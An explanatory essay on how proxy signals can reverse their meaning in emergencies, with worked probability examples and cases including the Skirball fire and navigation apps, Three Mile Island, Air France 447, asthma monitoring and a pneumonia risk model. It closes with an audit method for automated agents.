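# Signals that reverse their meaning in emergencies: how automated agents can detect the change and defer

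## What it means for a signal to reverse

A navigation program that picks an empty road usually saves the driver time and slightly lowers the chance of a collision. Near a wildfire, the same road may be empty because the people who live along it have fled, and the program then sends the driver towards the flames.

Many automated systems rely on an easy measurement, the *proxy*, because the thing that matters, the *target*, is hard to measure or shows itself too late. A trading program takes heavy trading as a sign that it will find buyers, and a monitoring system takes the absence of alarms as a sign that the plant is running well. A *regime* is a period or set of conditions in which the relation between proxy and target stays roughly the same. A *reversal* is a change of regime after which a reading that indicated safety indicates danger, or the other way round. A system that still interprets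 the proxy as it did before the reversal can mistake one for the other.

In symbols, write H for harm to the target and s for a reading, such as "the road is empty". P(H | s, normal) is then the probability of harm, given that reading, in the normal regime. The signal reverses when both of these hold:

P(H | s, normal) < P(H | not s, normal)

P(H | s, crisis) > P(H | not s, crisis)

Each line compares the reading with its alternative inside a single regime. A crisis that makes every road more dangerous therefore doesn't reverse the signal unless it makes the empty road worse than the busy one. The reading itself doesn't have to cause the harm. In the road example, the fire both empties the road and endangers the driver.

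### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. They give the chance that a trip ends in serious harm.

| | Normal regime | Crisis regime |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Busy road | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Suppose the agent can't tell whether there is a crisis and assigns one a probability of p. The chance of harm is 0.0001(1 − p) + 0.2p on the empty road and 0.0002(1 − p) + 0.02p on the busy road. The busy road is safer when 0.18p exceeds 0.0001(1 − p), which means p is above about 1 in 1,800. An agent that is 99.9% sure there is no crisis should therefore take the busy road, since its p is 1 in 1,000.

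The threshold is so low because the empty road adds far more risk in a crisis than it removes in normal times. It lowers the driver's chance of harm by 0.0001 in normal times and raises it by 0.18 in a crisis, which is 1,800 times as much. The exact threshold depends on the invented inputs. If the empty road's crisis risk were 0.03 instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 100.

The emptiness of the road is also evidence of a crisis. Suppose a crisis threatens the area on one trip in 10,000. That is well below the threshold, so an agent using this figure alone would choose the empty road. Suppose also that this road is empty on 5% of normal trips and 90% of crisis trips, while the other road is busy in both cases. By Bayes's rule, seeing the road empty multiplies the odds of a crisis by 0.90/0.05, or 18. This raises the probability of a crisis to about 1 in 560. The empty road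 then carries a risk of about 0.00046, compared with 0.00024 for the busy one, so the agent should take the busy road.

The more unusual an empty road is for the hour, the more it raises the probability of a crisis. At three in the morning, the same road might be empty on 90% of normal nights, just as often as in a crisis. The multiplier is 1, so the probability of a crisis stays at 1 in 10,000 and the empty road remains the right choice.

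### Why past data can hide a reversal

Engineers usually learn what a signal means from past records, which mix normal periods with crises. Suppose the records cover ten million trips on roads like the first one, with the same illustrative rates, and one trip in 100,000 falls in a crisis. Of the 100 crisis trips, 90 are on an empty road, and 18 of those end in harm. About 500,000 normal trips are also on an empty road, and 50 of those end in harm. In total, 68 trips on empty roads end in harm, or 1.4 per 10,000, compared with 2.0 per 10,000 on busy roads. Empty roads therefore look safer in the records, although in a crisis an empty road is ten times as dangerous as a busy one. The reversal can still be detected from where the harm fell, since 90 of the roughly half a million trips on empty roads account for more than a quarter of the harm on those roads.

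The pooled figure would still be unreliable if crises were more frequent. If one trip in 10,000 fell in a crisis, empty roads would show 4.6 harms per 10,000 trips, and the same analysis would lead to avoiding empty roads at all times, which is wrong in normal hours. With these rates, the conclusion changes when crises make up about one trip in 36,000. The pooled figure does not describe the risk in a crisis whether crises are more or less frequent than that.

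Pooling can even give an answer that is wrong in every regime. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) built artificial data in which the outcome rises with the measurement inside each of several environments, but a hidden variable shifts the environments against one another. A regression on the pooled data produced a falling line, an example of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to cope with changing conditions produced a similar error. Adding summary statistics of each environment to the regression, such as the mean and spread of the measurement, corrected the direction.

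Agents whose records contain no crisis are worse off, because they have no evidence of what the reading means in one. Records of normal conditions can also lack a reading. For example, they may never include a main road that is empty at six on a weekday evening. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states as a lemma that data determine a conditional probability only for readings that can occur in them, and that an average including other readings is arbitrary. For this reason, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the relation between inputs and outcomes only over inputs common to both conditions. Strictly speaking, a reading can reverse only if it occurs in both regimes. If a reading is wholly new, the agent has no old meaning to go by and is extrapolating, which may be just as dangerous.

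### Changes that resemble a reversal

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the three usual kinds, where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. In label shift, the base rate of the outcome, P(Y), changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same.

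A reversal is an extreme case of concept drift, also called concept shift, in which the relation changes so much that the order of the two risks flips. The condition that P(X) stays the same fits emergencies badly, because a fire changes both how many roads are empty and what an empty road means. Reddy and colleagues drop that condition and define concept shift by the changed relation alone. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) does the same, using the example of traffic lights, where the traffic in the minutes after a given count of vehicles in each lane can be very different from what followed the same count in training.

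The next table applies each kind of change to the illustrative road, starting from the normal regime.

| What changes | Harm on empty road | Harm on busy road | Safer road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Empty |
| Inputs alone: a holiday empties most roads | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Empty |
| Base rate: the odds of harm rise a hundredfold | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | Empty |
| Noise: the traffic sensor reports at random | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Neither |
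| Reversal | 0.2 | 0.02 | Busy |

When only the inputs shift, each reading still means what it did before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of features tied to brightness and contrast, which can change while the objects stay the same. A model may still make errors on such inputs if it has seen few like them, but the relationship it learned between readings and their meaning has not reversed.

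A changed base rate cannot reverse a signal by itself. Under label shift, the base rate of harm changes, but harmful and harmless trips each produce a given reading at the same rate as before. By Bayes's rule, the odds of harm then change by the same factor on the empty road and the busy road, so whichever road was riskier stays riskier. The base rate still affects what share of alarms are false, which matters a great deal in alarm monitoring.

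Noise brings the two risks closer together but doesn't change which is higher. A designer who mistakes a reversal for noise will give the signal less weight, which is a sensible response to noise but doesn't help much with a reversal. If two routes differ only in traffic, an agent that puts any positive weight on emptiness will still choose the evacuated road.

### Goodhart's law

The changes described so far come from outside the agent, but a proxy can also fail because someone tries to influence it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. (Her "target" is the proxy in the vocabulary used above.) *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,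 2018) divides these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. The types also apply to training a model against an imperfect proxy, but the question here is which of them can reverse a signal.

#### Regressional

When a proxy equals the target plus random error, picking the highest reading also tends to pick an error that inflates it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate will probably play less well than their height suggests, but is still the best choice if height is all you know.

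This type cannot produce a reversal as long as the error is independent of the target. A higher target value never lowers the chance that the proxy exceeds a given threshold, so the average target value among cases above the threshold is at least as high as the overall average.

When a signal's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, the signal can become worthless at the extreme, but no worse than that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that normally distributed error only weakens the proxy, and very slowly. But with a bounded target and an error that follows a power law, the correlation between proxy and target turns negative among the top readings, so that past some point a higher reading goes with a lower expected target. They estimate that even a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and target may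 not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%. Yet the expected target falls only to its value without selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves the same limit for a wider class of heavy-tailed errors.

All of this assumes that the error is independent of the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is thickest where the target is worst. Pushing the proxy up then drives the expected target down without limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse a case where large errors tend to accompany small target values. As the proxy rises, the expected target falls towards zero, the lowest value it can take. They call this the strong form of the law, to distinguish it from a benign form in which the correlation fades but the target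 keeps improving. The evacuated road resembles the strong form. Danger empties the road, so the gap between how safe it looks and how safe it is grows with the danger.

#### Extremal

When the proxy takes an extreme value, conditions may differ from those in which people observed its relation to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the learned rule was a simplification that held well enough over the usual range. They call the second a change in regime, and it comes closest to a reversal. In their model, the target equals the proxy plus x up to some boundary, and the proxy plus y beyond it. If y is far enough below x, readings just past the boundary go with worse outcomes than readings just short of it. They mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference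 between the regressional and extremal types to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and judges the extremal type harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

Extremal failure can produce a reversal, but reversals can also happen without it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an extreme reading marks the new regime. A fire changes the regime from outside, and the reading may be ordinary, since the same road is empty every night. An agent that only avoids extreme readings is therefore not protected. Optimization makes the problem worse, because a program that ranks a district's roads by emptiness will tend to put the evacuated ones at the top. Los Angeles police warned drivers about this danger during the 2017 Skirball fire.

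#### Causal

The person or system in charge can break the link between proxy and target by acting on the world. A teacher who alters test scores changes the proxy but not the pupils' learning. Usually such an action only destroys information, leaving the proxy as noise. The signal reverses only if the action also damages the target. A routing program can do this in ordinary traffic by sending so many drivers to the same empty lane that an empty lane comes to predict a jam ten minutes later.

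#### Adversarial

In this type, other people with their own goals respond to the proxy. They can cause a reversal, because someone who knows that an agent trusts a reading can produce that reading where the danger is. A burglar who disables the alarms before breaking in makes silence a sign of burglary. People can also cause a reversal without malice, as in a story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell and treat as possibly legendary, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect the bounty, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

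### The objection that the model left out a variable

A statistician may reply that nothing reversed and that the model simply lacked a variable. Once the model includes "fire nearby", an empty road has one fixed meaning when there is a fire and another when there isn't.

Much of this objection is right. Reddy and colleagues explain that when a hidden variable influences both the measurement and the outcome, the observed relation between the two can change even though their relation given that variable stays constant. Cai and colleagues show this with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and applied it in Maryland, where accuracy fell to 61%. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Their method traced much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. A new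 model that included education, again fitted only on West Virginia, reached 70% in Maryland. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden common causes. The objection is also good engineering advice, because, as Cai and colleagues point out, recording one more variable often costs less than gathering enough new data to refit the model.

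Adding the variable still doesn't make emptiness a simple indicator of safety, because emptiness has opposite effects with and without a fire. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the two inequalities at the start describe the same fact.

The larger difficulty is that the agent may be unable to observe the fire. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) describes the relation such an agent sees as an average of the true relations, weighted by the probability of each value of the hidden variable given the readings. In the road example, that average is the earlier expression 0.0001(1 − p) + 0.2p. Even if the true relations never change, the agent's best choice can change when p does. Describing the problem as a missing variable does not change this calculation.

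Sometimes the readings contain evidence of the hidden variable, such as a road emptying at an unusual hour, and the agent can use it to recover some of the missing information. Zuo and Wang tested a method that uses such evidence to decide which measurements to trust. On bicycle rental data from Washington, D.C., its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression, a modest improvement.

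They also prove that this has a limit. In their example, the outcome depends on a hidden cause and an observed one, and a third measurement serves as a proxy for the hidden cause. Extra variation in the hidden cause makes the proxy more informative, while the same amount of extra variation in the proxy itself makes it less informative, and with enough of it the agent does better to drop the proxy. The readings have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no rule that uses only the readings can choose correctly in both. The agent needs another source of information, such as a fire map, a second sensor that would not fail for the same reason, or a person who knows what is happening. For example, a road emptied by an evacuation and a road emptied by a factory holiday can produce the same traffic counts, so an agent that has only the counts will treat them alike.

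## Finding the signals that could reverse before an emergency

Designers can't give an agent a second source of information for every signal, so they have to work out in advance which signals are at risk of reversing. They can do this with an audit, in which they write down each signal's reassuring reading, list the hazards the agent might meet, and ask five questions about each pair of signal and hazard.

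1. Would the hazard drive away the people who produce the reading? Residents who flee a fire leave an empty road behind them.
2. Would it disable or saturate the sensor, or break the link between what the sensor measures and what matters? In 2003, alarm software at an Ohio power company failed during the run-up to a blackout, and its operators took a quiet screen for a quiet grid.
3. Would it exhaust a protective response that had been shaping the reading? An asthma patient's carbon dioxide can return to normal because the patient is too tired to breathe hard.
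4. Would other people or programs respond to the reading and so distort it? In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs passed contracts back and forth, and volume rose while willing buyers disappeared.
5. Did past readings depend on a treatment or precaution that the agent's own decision would remove? Asthma once looked like protection against dying of pneumonia, because asthmatic patients got better care.

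A "yes" shows only that the meaning of the reading could change. To judge whether it would reverse, ask whether the reassuring reading would be more common in dangerous places than in safe ones during the emergency. In the earlier notation, with s as the reassuring reading, the condition is

P(s | H, crisis) > P(s | not H, crisis)

This is equivalent, by Bayes's rule, to the crisis half of the definition of a reversal, but it is often easier to judge. An engineer who knows a sensor can usually predict what it will do under two metres of water without knowing how many people would drown there.

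### When the hazard reaches the sensor

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, maintained that pressure, and operators learned to watch the tank's water level. *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979) gives the rule as "If it is high enough, there is enough water." The rule was sound in normal operation. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains that the vessel around the reactor core was always full to the top, so the plant had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. Operators used the pressurizer level as a proxy for that.

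The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the events of 28 March 1979. Just after four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed, to let off pressure. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and coolant drained through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

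While coolant escaped, the level in the pressurizer went up.

| Time since the pumps stopped | What happened | Pressurizer level |
|---|---|---|
| 48 seconds | Operators were adding water faster than the valve released it | Rising |
| 1 minute 45 seconds | The steam generators boiled dry, so the coolant heated up and expanded | Rising |
| 2 minutes | Pressure dropped sharply and emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute | Rising |
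| Under 6 minutes | Coolant in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer | Rising further |

At first the rising level reading was partly accurate, because more water was entering than leaving. Once the coolant boiled, the steam that displaced water from the reactor also raised the reading.

The operators had learned never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because it would lose the steam that makes pressure easy to control. When they saw the level climbing, they concluded they had too much water. One of them, Edward Frederick, shut down one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, and the crew then began draining coolant. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the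 operators had not cut back the emergency pumps.

The Commission's account doesn't describe the level gauge as faulty, so an auditor who asked only whether the gauge could break would have passed it. The second question therefore also covers the link between the measurement and the target.

The operators could have checked the level against the pressure, which was falling while the level rose. The Commission judged that the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature should have alerted them to a leak. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, reached the site at about 4:45 and later testified that he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low.

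Another signal had lost its value before the accident. One emergency procedure listed 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for a while, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered ordinary readings of about 198°F and sometimes just over 200°F. On the night of the accident, the pipe reached 285°F. Zewe recalled a figure of about 230°F and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief, normal opening. An auditor who relies on a second signal should check how it behaves on ordinary days, because people stop believing a signal that is always near its limit.

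#### A warning that stopped as the danger grew

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

The A330's stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", sounded when the angle of attack passed a threshold. But if all three measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the system treated the angle readings as invalid and the warning could not sound, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator. The angle sensors need enough airflow to work, so without this rule they could have set off false warnings.

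Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The pilot who took over raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. At 2:10:51, with the angle of attack at about 6 degrees, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot kept making nose-up inputs. After 54 seconds the warning stopped because the measured speeds had become too low for it to work. By then the stall was much deeper than when the warning started, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees and the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

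About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. The BEA found that at least twice the pilot seems to have responded to the warning by raising the nose again, which increased the angle, lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning. An automatic controller designed to keep the warning silent would also have raised the nose.

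The reversal is clear, but it probably didn't cause the crash. BEA considered that the aircraft was doubtless already beyond recovery when the warning began to stop and start. The interruptions may have made it much harder for the captain, who had just returned from a rest break, to work out what was wrong, but they can't explain why the crew failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning. BEA noted that crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss stall warnings as spurious, and that the cockpit didn't display the angle of attack. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, the investigators recommended a review of how the warning works at very low airspeeds.

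An auditor would fault how the system handled a missing measurement. The aircraft could be stalled, not stalled, or in a condition the system couldn't assess, and the system was silent in both of the last two cases. A separate "unknown" state would have distinguished them. The aircraft was also falling fast with its nose up and its engines near full power, which was evidence of a stall that didn't depend on the 60-knot rule.

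### When a protective response runs out

Narrowed airways during an asthma attack make the patient breathe faster. Fast breathing removes carbon dioxide from the blood, so early in an attack the level usually drops below the normal range of roughly 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury. *Severe hypocapnia-induced coma in an asthma patient* describes how, as the breathing muscles tire, the level may drift back to normal and then above it, a sign that breathing may soon fail. *Acute Severe Asthma in Adolescent and Adult Patients* attributes high carbon dioxide partly to this fatigue and partly to a mismatch between air flow and blood flow in the lungs.

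A reading of 40 can therefore come from a healthy person or from someone close to needing a ventilator. An alarm set to sound whenever the level leaves the normal range would go off early in the attack, while the patient is still compensating, and then stop as the patient becomes exhausted.

A level that rises from 30 to 40 may mean that the muscles are failing, or that the medicine has worked and the patient no longer needs to breathe so fast. The direction of change doesn't distinguish the two, so the monitor needs a second measurement that improves with recovery but not with exhaustion.

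*ALAT-SEPAR Consensus on the Definition and Classification of Asthma Exacerbations by Severity* gives several candidates. Its expert panel agreed that the signs of a severe attack include more than 30 breaths a minute, a heart rate above 120, blood oxygen saturation below 90%, speech in single words, and a peak flow (the fastest rate at which the patient can breathe out) of less than half the patient's usual value. The panel reserved a carbon dioxide level above 45 for very severe attacks, so that criterion alone would miss a patient whose level is still rising through the normal range.

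Breathing rate is the weakest of these checks on carbon dioxide, because it can reverse for the same reason. *Management of Children with Acute Asthma Attack* lists fast breathing that gives way to slow breathing among the signs of impending respiratory failure. In an exhausted patient, tired muscles can make both the breathing rate and the carbon dioxide level look normal, so their agreement isn't evidence that the patient is well. Peak flow and speech are better checks, since exhaustion doesn't improve either.

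The research doesn't support using carbon dioxide as a simple scale of severity in either direction. *Acid-Base Disturbances in Patients with Asthma* cites one study in which the level was higher in asthmatic patients who died. It also cites a study of 177 events in 139 children, where low oxygen tracked the degree of airway obstruction but carbon dioxide did not. That result could occur because the level first falls and then rises, or because the sample included children without symptoms.

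Outside medicine, the protective response may be a backup battery taking over or staff working overtime to keep deliveries on schedule. The output stays normal until the reserve is gone, so the most useful second measurement is how much of the reserve is left.

### When the record contains a precaution

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's programs learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

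Asthmatic patients in the records did die of pneumonia less often than pneumonia patients in general, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was very effective. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the care that made the risk low.

If q is the share of asthmatic patients who received intensive care, the records give

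P(death | asthma) = q × P(death | asthma, intensive care) + (1 − q) × P(death | asthma, other care)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of asthmatic patients received intensive care and 6% of them died, while 30% of the rest died. The overall death rate for asthmatic patients would be 8.4%, lower than the 10.9% for all pneumonia patients in the data that Caruana and colleagues analysed, so asthma would look protective. If the hospital now sends asthmatic patients home, and home care is no better than the "other care" in the records, their death rate becomes 30%. More records from the old practice wouldn't correct the error, because 8.4% is the right rate for patients treated as before. Here the agent's own decision changes the regime, without an outside emergency.

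The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. They knew ways to repair the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death.

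Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that people can read as a set of graphs, one for each feature plus ten for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the other methods they compared, so making the model readable didn't reduce accuracy here. The asthma pattern appeared again. A doctor could delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

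The graphs also showed other features for an auditor to check. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The dataset recorded a blood test as 0 when staff had not done it or had assumed a normal result. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because staff seldom order the test for people who look healthy. The 0 was a sign of lower risk only as long as staff tested everyone they were worried about. If the laboratory couldn't run tests one night, very ill patients would get a 0 as well.

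The explanation for the asthma pattern rests on medical judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's later account, reports doctors saying that asthmatic patients "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care, and that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The difference between these explanations matters for the fifth question, because sending a patient home takes away intensive care but not the benefit of having come in early. How much the risk would rise depends on how much intensive care and early arrival each contributed, and their effects can't be separated using records in which nearly every asthmatic patient had both.

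### Auditing a delivery dispatcher

A hypothetical agent assigns deliveries to bicycle and van couriers in a city with a river and surrounding dry hills. Its designers want the couriers to be safe and the parcels to arrive on time. They list fire, flood, heat and frost as hazards, then review five signals the agent uses.

| Signal and reassuring reading | How it could reverse | Corroborating signal | Action if the two disagree |
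|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on a road: light | Residents have fled a fire | The fire service's map of closed areas | Treat the road as closed |
| Water sensor in an underpass: dry | Deep water short-circuits the sensor, which then reports "dry" | A rain gauge on high ground | Avoid the underpass until someone has looked at it |
| Couriers' cooling stops on a hot day: back to the usual number | Couriers have used up their paid breaks and keep riding while they overheat | Air temperature and hours since the last long rest | Give the courier a paid rest and have a supervisor call |
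| Couriers waiting in a district: many | Rival firms' bonuses have drawn couriers into a flooding area | The weather service's flood warnings | Send nobody else and withdraw any bonus |
| Past crashes on a hill road: few | The previous dispatcher kept bicycles off the road in frost | The old dispatch rules and the road temperature | Keep bicycles off the road in frost |

The underpass sensor shows how to tell a reversal from an ordinary fault. Suppose a city has sensors in 100 underpasses. In a bad storm, 70 stay dry, 20 have shallow water that a van can cross, and 10 have deep water. The sensors work in dry and shallow conditions, but deep water disables nine of the ten it reaches. The agent then receives 79 "dry" readings, nine of them from deep water, and 21 "wet" readings, one of them from deep water. The signal has reversed, because an underpass that reads dry has an 11% chance of having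 deep water, while one that reads wet has a 5% chance.

If deep water disabled only five of the ten sensors, 7% of the underpasses that read dry would be deep in water, compared with 20% of those that read wet. The sensor would be less reliable, but "dry" would still be the safer reading. By the test given earlier, the signal reverses when the share of deep underpasses that read dry is higher than the share of passable ones that do. Here 70 of the 90 passable underpasses read dry, or 78%, so the signal reverses when deep water disables at least eight of the ten sensors. The designers therefore need to know how the sensor behaves when submerged, which they can test in a bucket of water.

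The number of cooling stops can be ambiguous in the same way as carbon dioxide levels in asthma. Couriers stop more often as the day gets hotter, and a return to the usual number could mean that they have cooled down or that they have no paid breaks left. Air temperature helps to tell the two apart, because it doesn't fall when couriers run out of breaks.

A crowd of waiting couriers is normally a good sign, since couriers gather where work is steady and riding is easy. In a flood, the couriers who know the district may leave first. Rival firms then raise their bonuses to replace them, which draws in people who don't know the district. If the agent treats the crowd as a sign of safety and sends more couriers, the crowd grows and looks like stronger evidence that the district is safe.

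The hill road has few recorded crashes, but the records include hardly any bicycles in frost. The designers can learn this only by asking what the previous dispatcher did, because the rule isn't recorded in the crash figures. If they dropped the rule because the road has a good record, they would repeat the asthma mistake.

Designers should also audit the corroborating signals. The fire map and the flood warnings may both reach the agent over the same mobile network, so one failed mast could cut off both. If the agent interprets a missing map as a map with no closures, it has the same fault as the stall warning. It should record "unknown" and act as if the two signals disagreed. In the underpass case this adds a detour of a few minutes, which is short enough to accept on every stormy day. Closing a whole district whenever a map arrives late would be far more disruptive, and the designers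 would have to weigh that disruption against the harm the closure might prevent.

### What an audit can miss

Reversals are easier to recognize in hindsight. Anyone who knows about the stuck valve can see that a high pressurizer level proved little, but the planners of the 1970s were thinking about different accidents. According to the Commission, engineers had studied the sudden break of a large pipe in great detail and paid much less attention to small leaks. An auditor working from their list of hazards could have asked all five questions about the level gauge and still missed the reversal.

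Hindsight is only part of the explanation, though. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, warned in a memo that operators in an earlier incident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but no new ones followed. The trade publication BTW Media describes such an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, where a relief valve also stuck open and the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. Near misses like this are the best source of hazards for an audit because nobody has to imagine them. But an audit helps only if its findings reach the people or programs that act on the signal.

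An audit can also flag too many signals. One can imagine a way for almost any signal to reverse, and a team can't afford a second sensor for each. Caruana and colleagues could only suspect that better care explained the low risk of patients with chest pain, and they recommended further investigation before anyone edited the model. Testing whether the reassuring reading would be more common in dangerous places eliminates some of the weaker explanations. The team then has to rank the remaining signals by how much harm the agent could do by trusting them.

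These cases also don't show what share of future reversals a careful team would find through an audit. Most of them are known because something went badly wrong, and nobody audited the signals beforehand with these five questions. The cases do establish that the mechanisms are real.

Designers can partly protect an agent against hazards they failed to list by recording which signals normally move together. The agent can then raise an alarm when two of them diverge, even if nobody foresaw why they would. Kunder told the Commission that pressurizer level and pressure "have always performed consistently", so at Three Mile Island such a rule could have flagged the problem within the first minute, when the level began to rise while the pressure was still falling. It would not have identified the stuck valve, and it would have been useless if both readings had been wrong in the same direction.

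## Routing traffic when an empty road may be an evacuated one

When a navigation service has no live data about a street, it falls back on the street's history. On an evacuated street, the missing traffic and the history both suggest an easy drive, and both can easily be wrong.

### How a navigation service chooses a route

*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes how Google predicts traffic and chooses routes. Phones running the app send their positions, which show how fast traffic is moving on each stretch of road. A driver may not reach the far end of a route for 50 minutes, so Google combines current speeds with records of how traffic usually moves there at that hour. Traffic on one California freeway, for example, typically moves at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning but at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google also considers each road's surface, size and directness,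 closures reported by governments, and drivers' reports of crashes and blocked lanes.

The companies keep their exact formulas secret, but a simplified version is enough to show the problem. The program gives each stretch of road a cost, adds up the costs along each candidate route and picks the lowest total:

cost of a route = sum of (length ÷ predicted speed) + any penalties

Driving a mile takes two minutes at 30 miles an hour and twelve minutes at 5. This calculation leaves out danger unless someone adds a penalty for the dangerous road or removes it from the map.

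An evacuated street has hardly any phones on it to provide live traffic data. Google tells developers that its predictions rely more heavily on historical data on roads with few live signals. If traffic on the street normally flows, the program keeps giving it a normal speed. The fire may also have closed a freeway and slowed every road that took the freeway's traffic. The program can then route drivers onto the evacuated street because the roads around it look slower, even if the street looks no faster than usual.

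When lockdowns in early 2020 cut traffic by up to half, Google changed its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older data, as Lau explains. That suits a change that lasts for months, but it wouldn't help on the afternoon of a fire, because traffic on an evacuated street would have been normal for the previous two weeks.

### The Skirball fire

On 6 December 2017 the Skirball fire closed the 405 freeway through the Sepulveda Pass in Los Angeles. According to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), officials said that some drivers trying to get round the fire had followed navigation apps into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders.

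A USA TODAY reporter on the way to cover the fires asked Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, for another way to the Getty Center museum (KARE 11, 2017). Waze suggested back streets through Bel Air, with a turn onto Bellagio Road. A police officer at that junction was stopping drivers because the road led into the fire, but the app showed neither a closure nor a fire. One driver wrote on Twitter that Waze had offered a route through a wildfire that would save eight minutes, and another complained that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still suggested the 405.

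Accounts differ on how strong the police warning was. KPCC reported that the Los Angeles Police Department had told drivers not to use navigation apps to find their way out of a fire zone. But police representative Anibal Lopez told Slate that the department was only asking people in some areas to use them with caution. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) also reported that officials at roadblocks had turned back cars that the apps had sent there.

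News of a closure took time to reach the apps. Officers in the field reported the closure, and their report went through several checks before the city's Department of Transportation passed it to Waze. The department had no such arrangement with Google Maps, though Google Maps received some alerts from Waze. According to KPCC, nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone.

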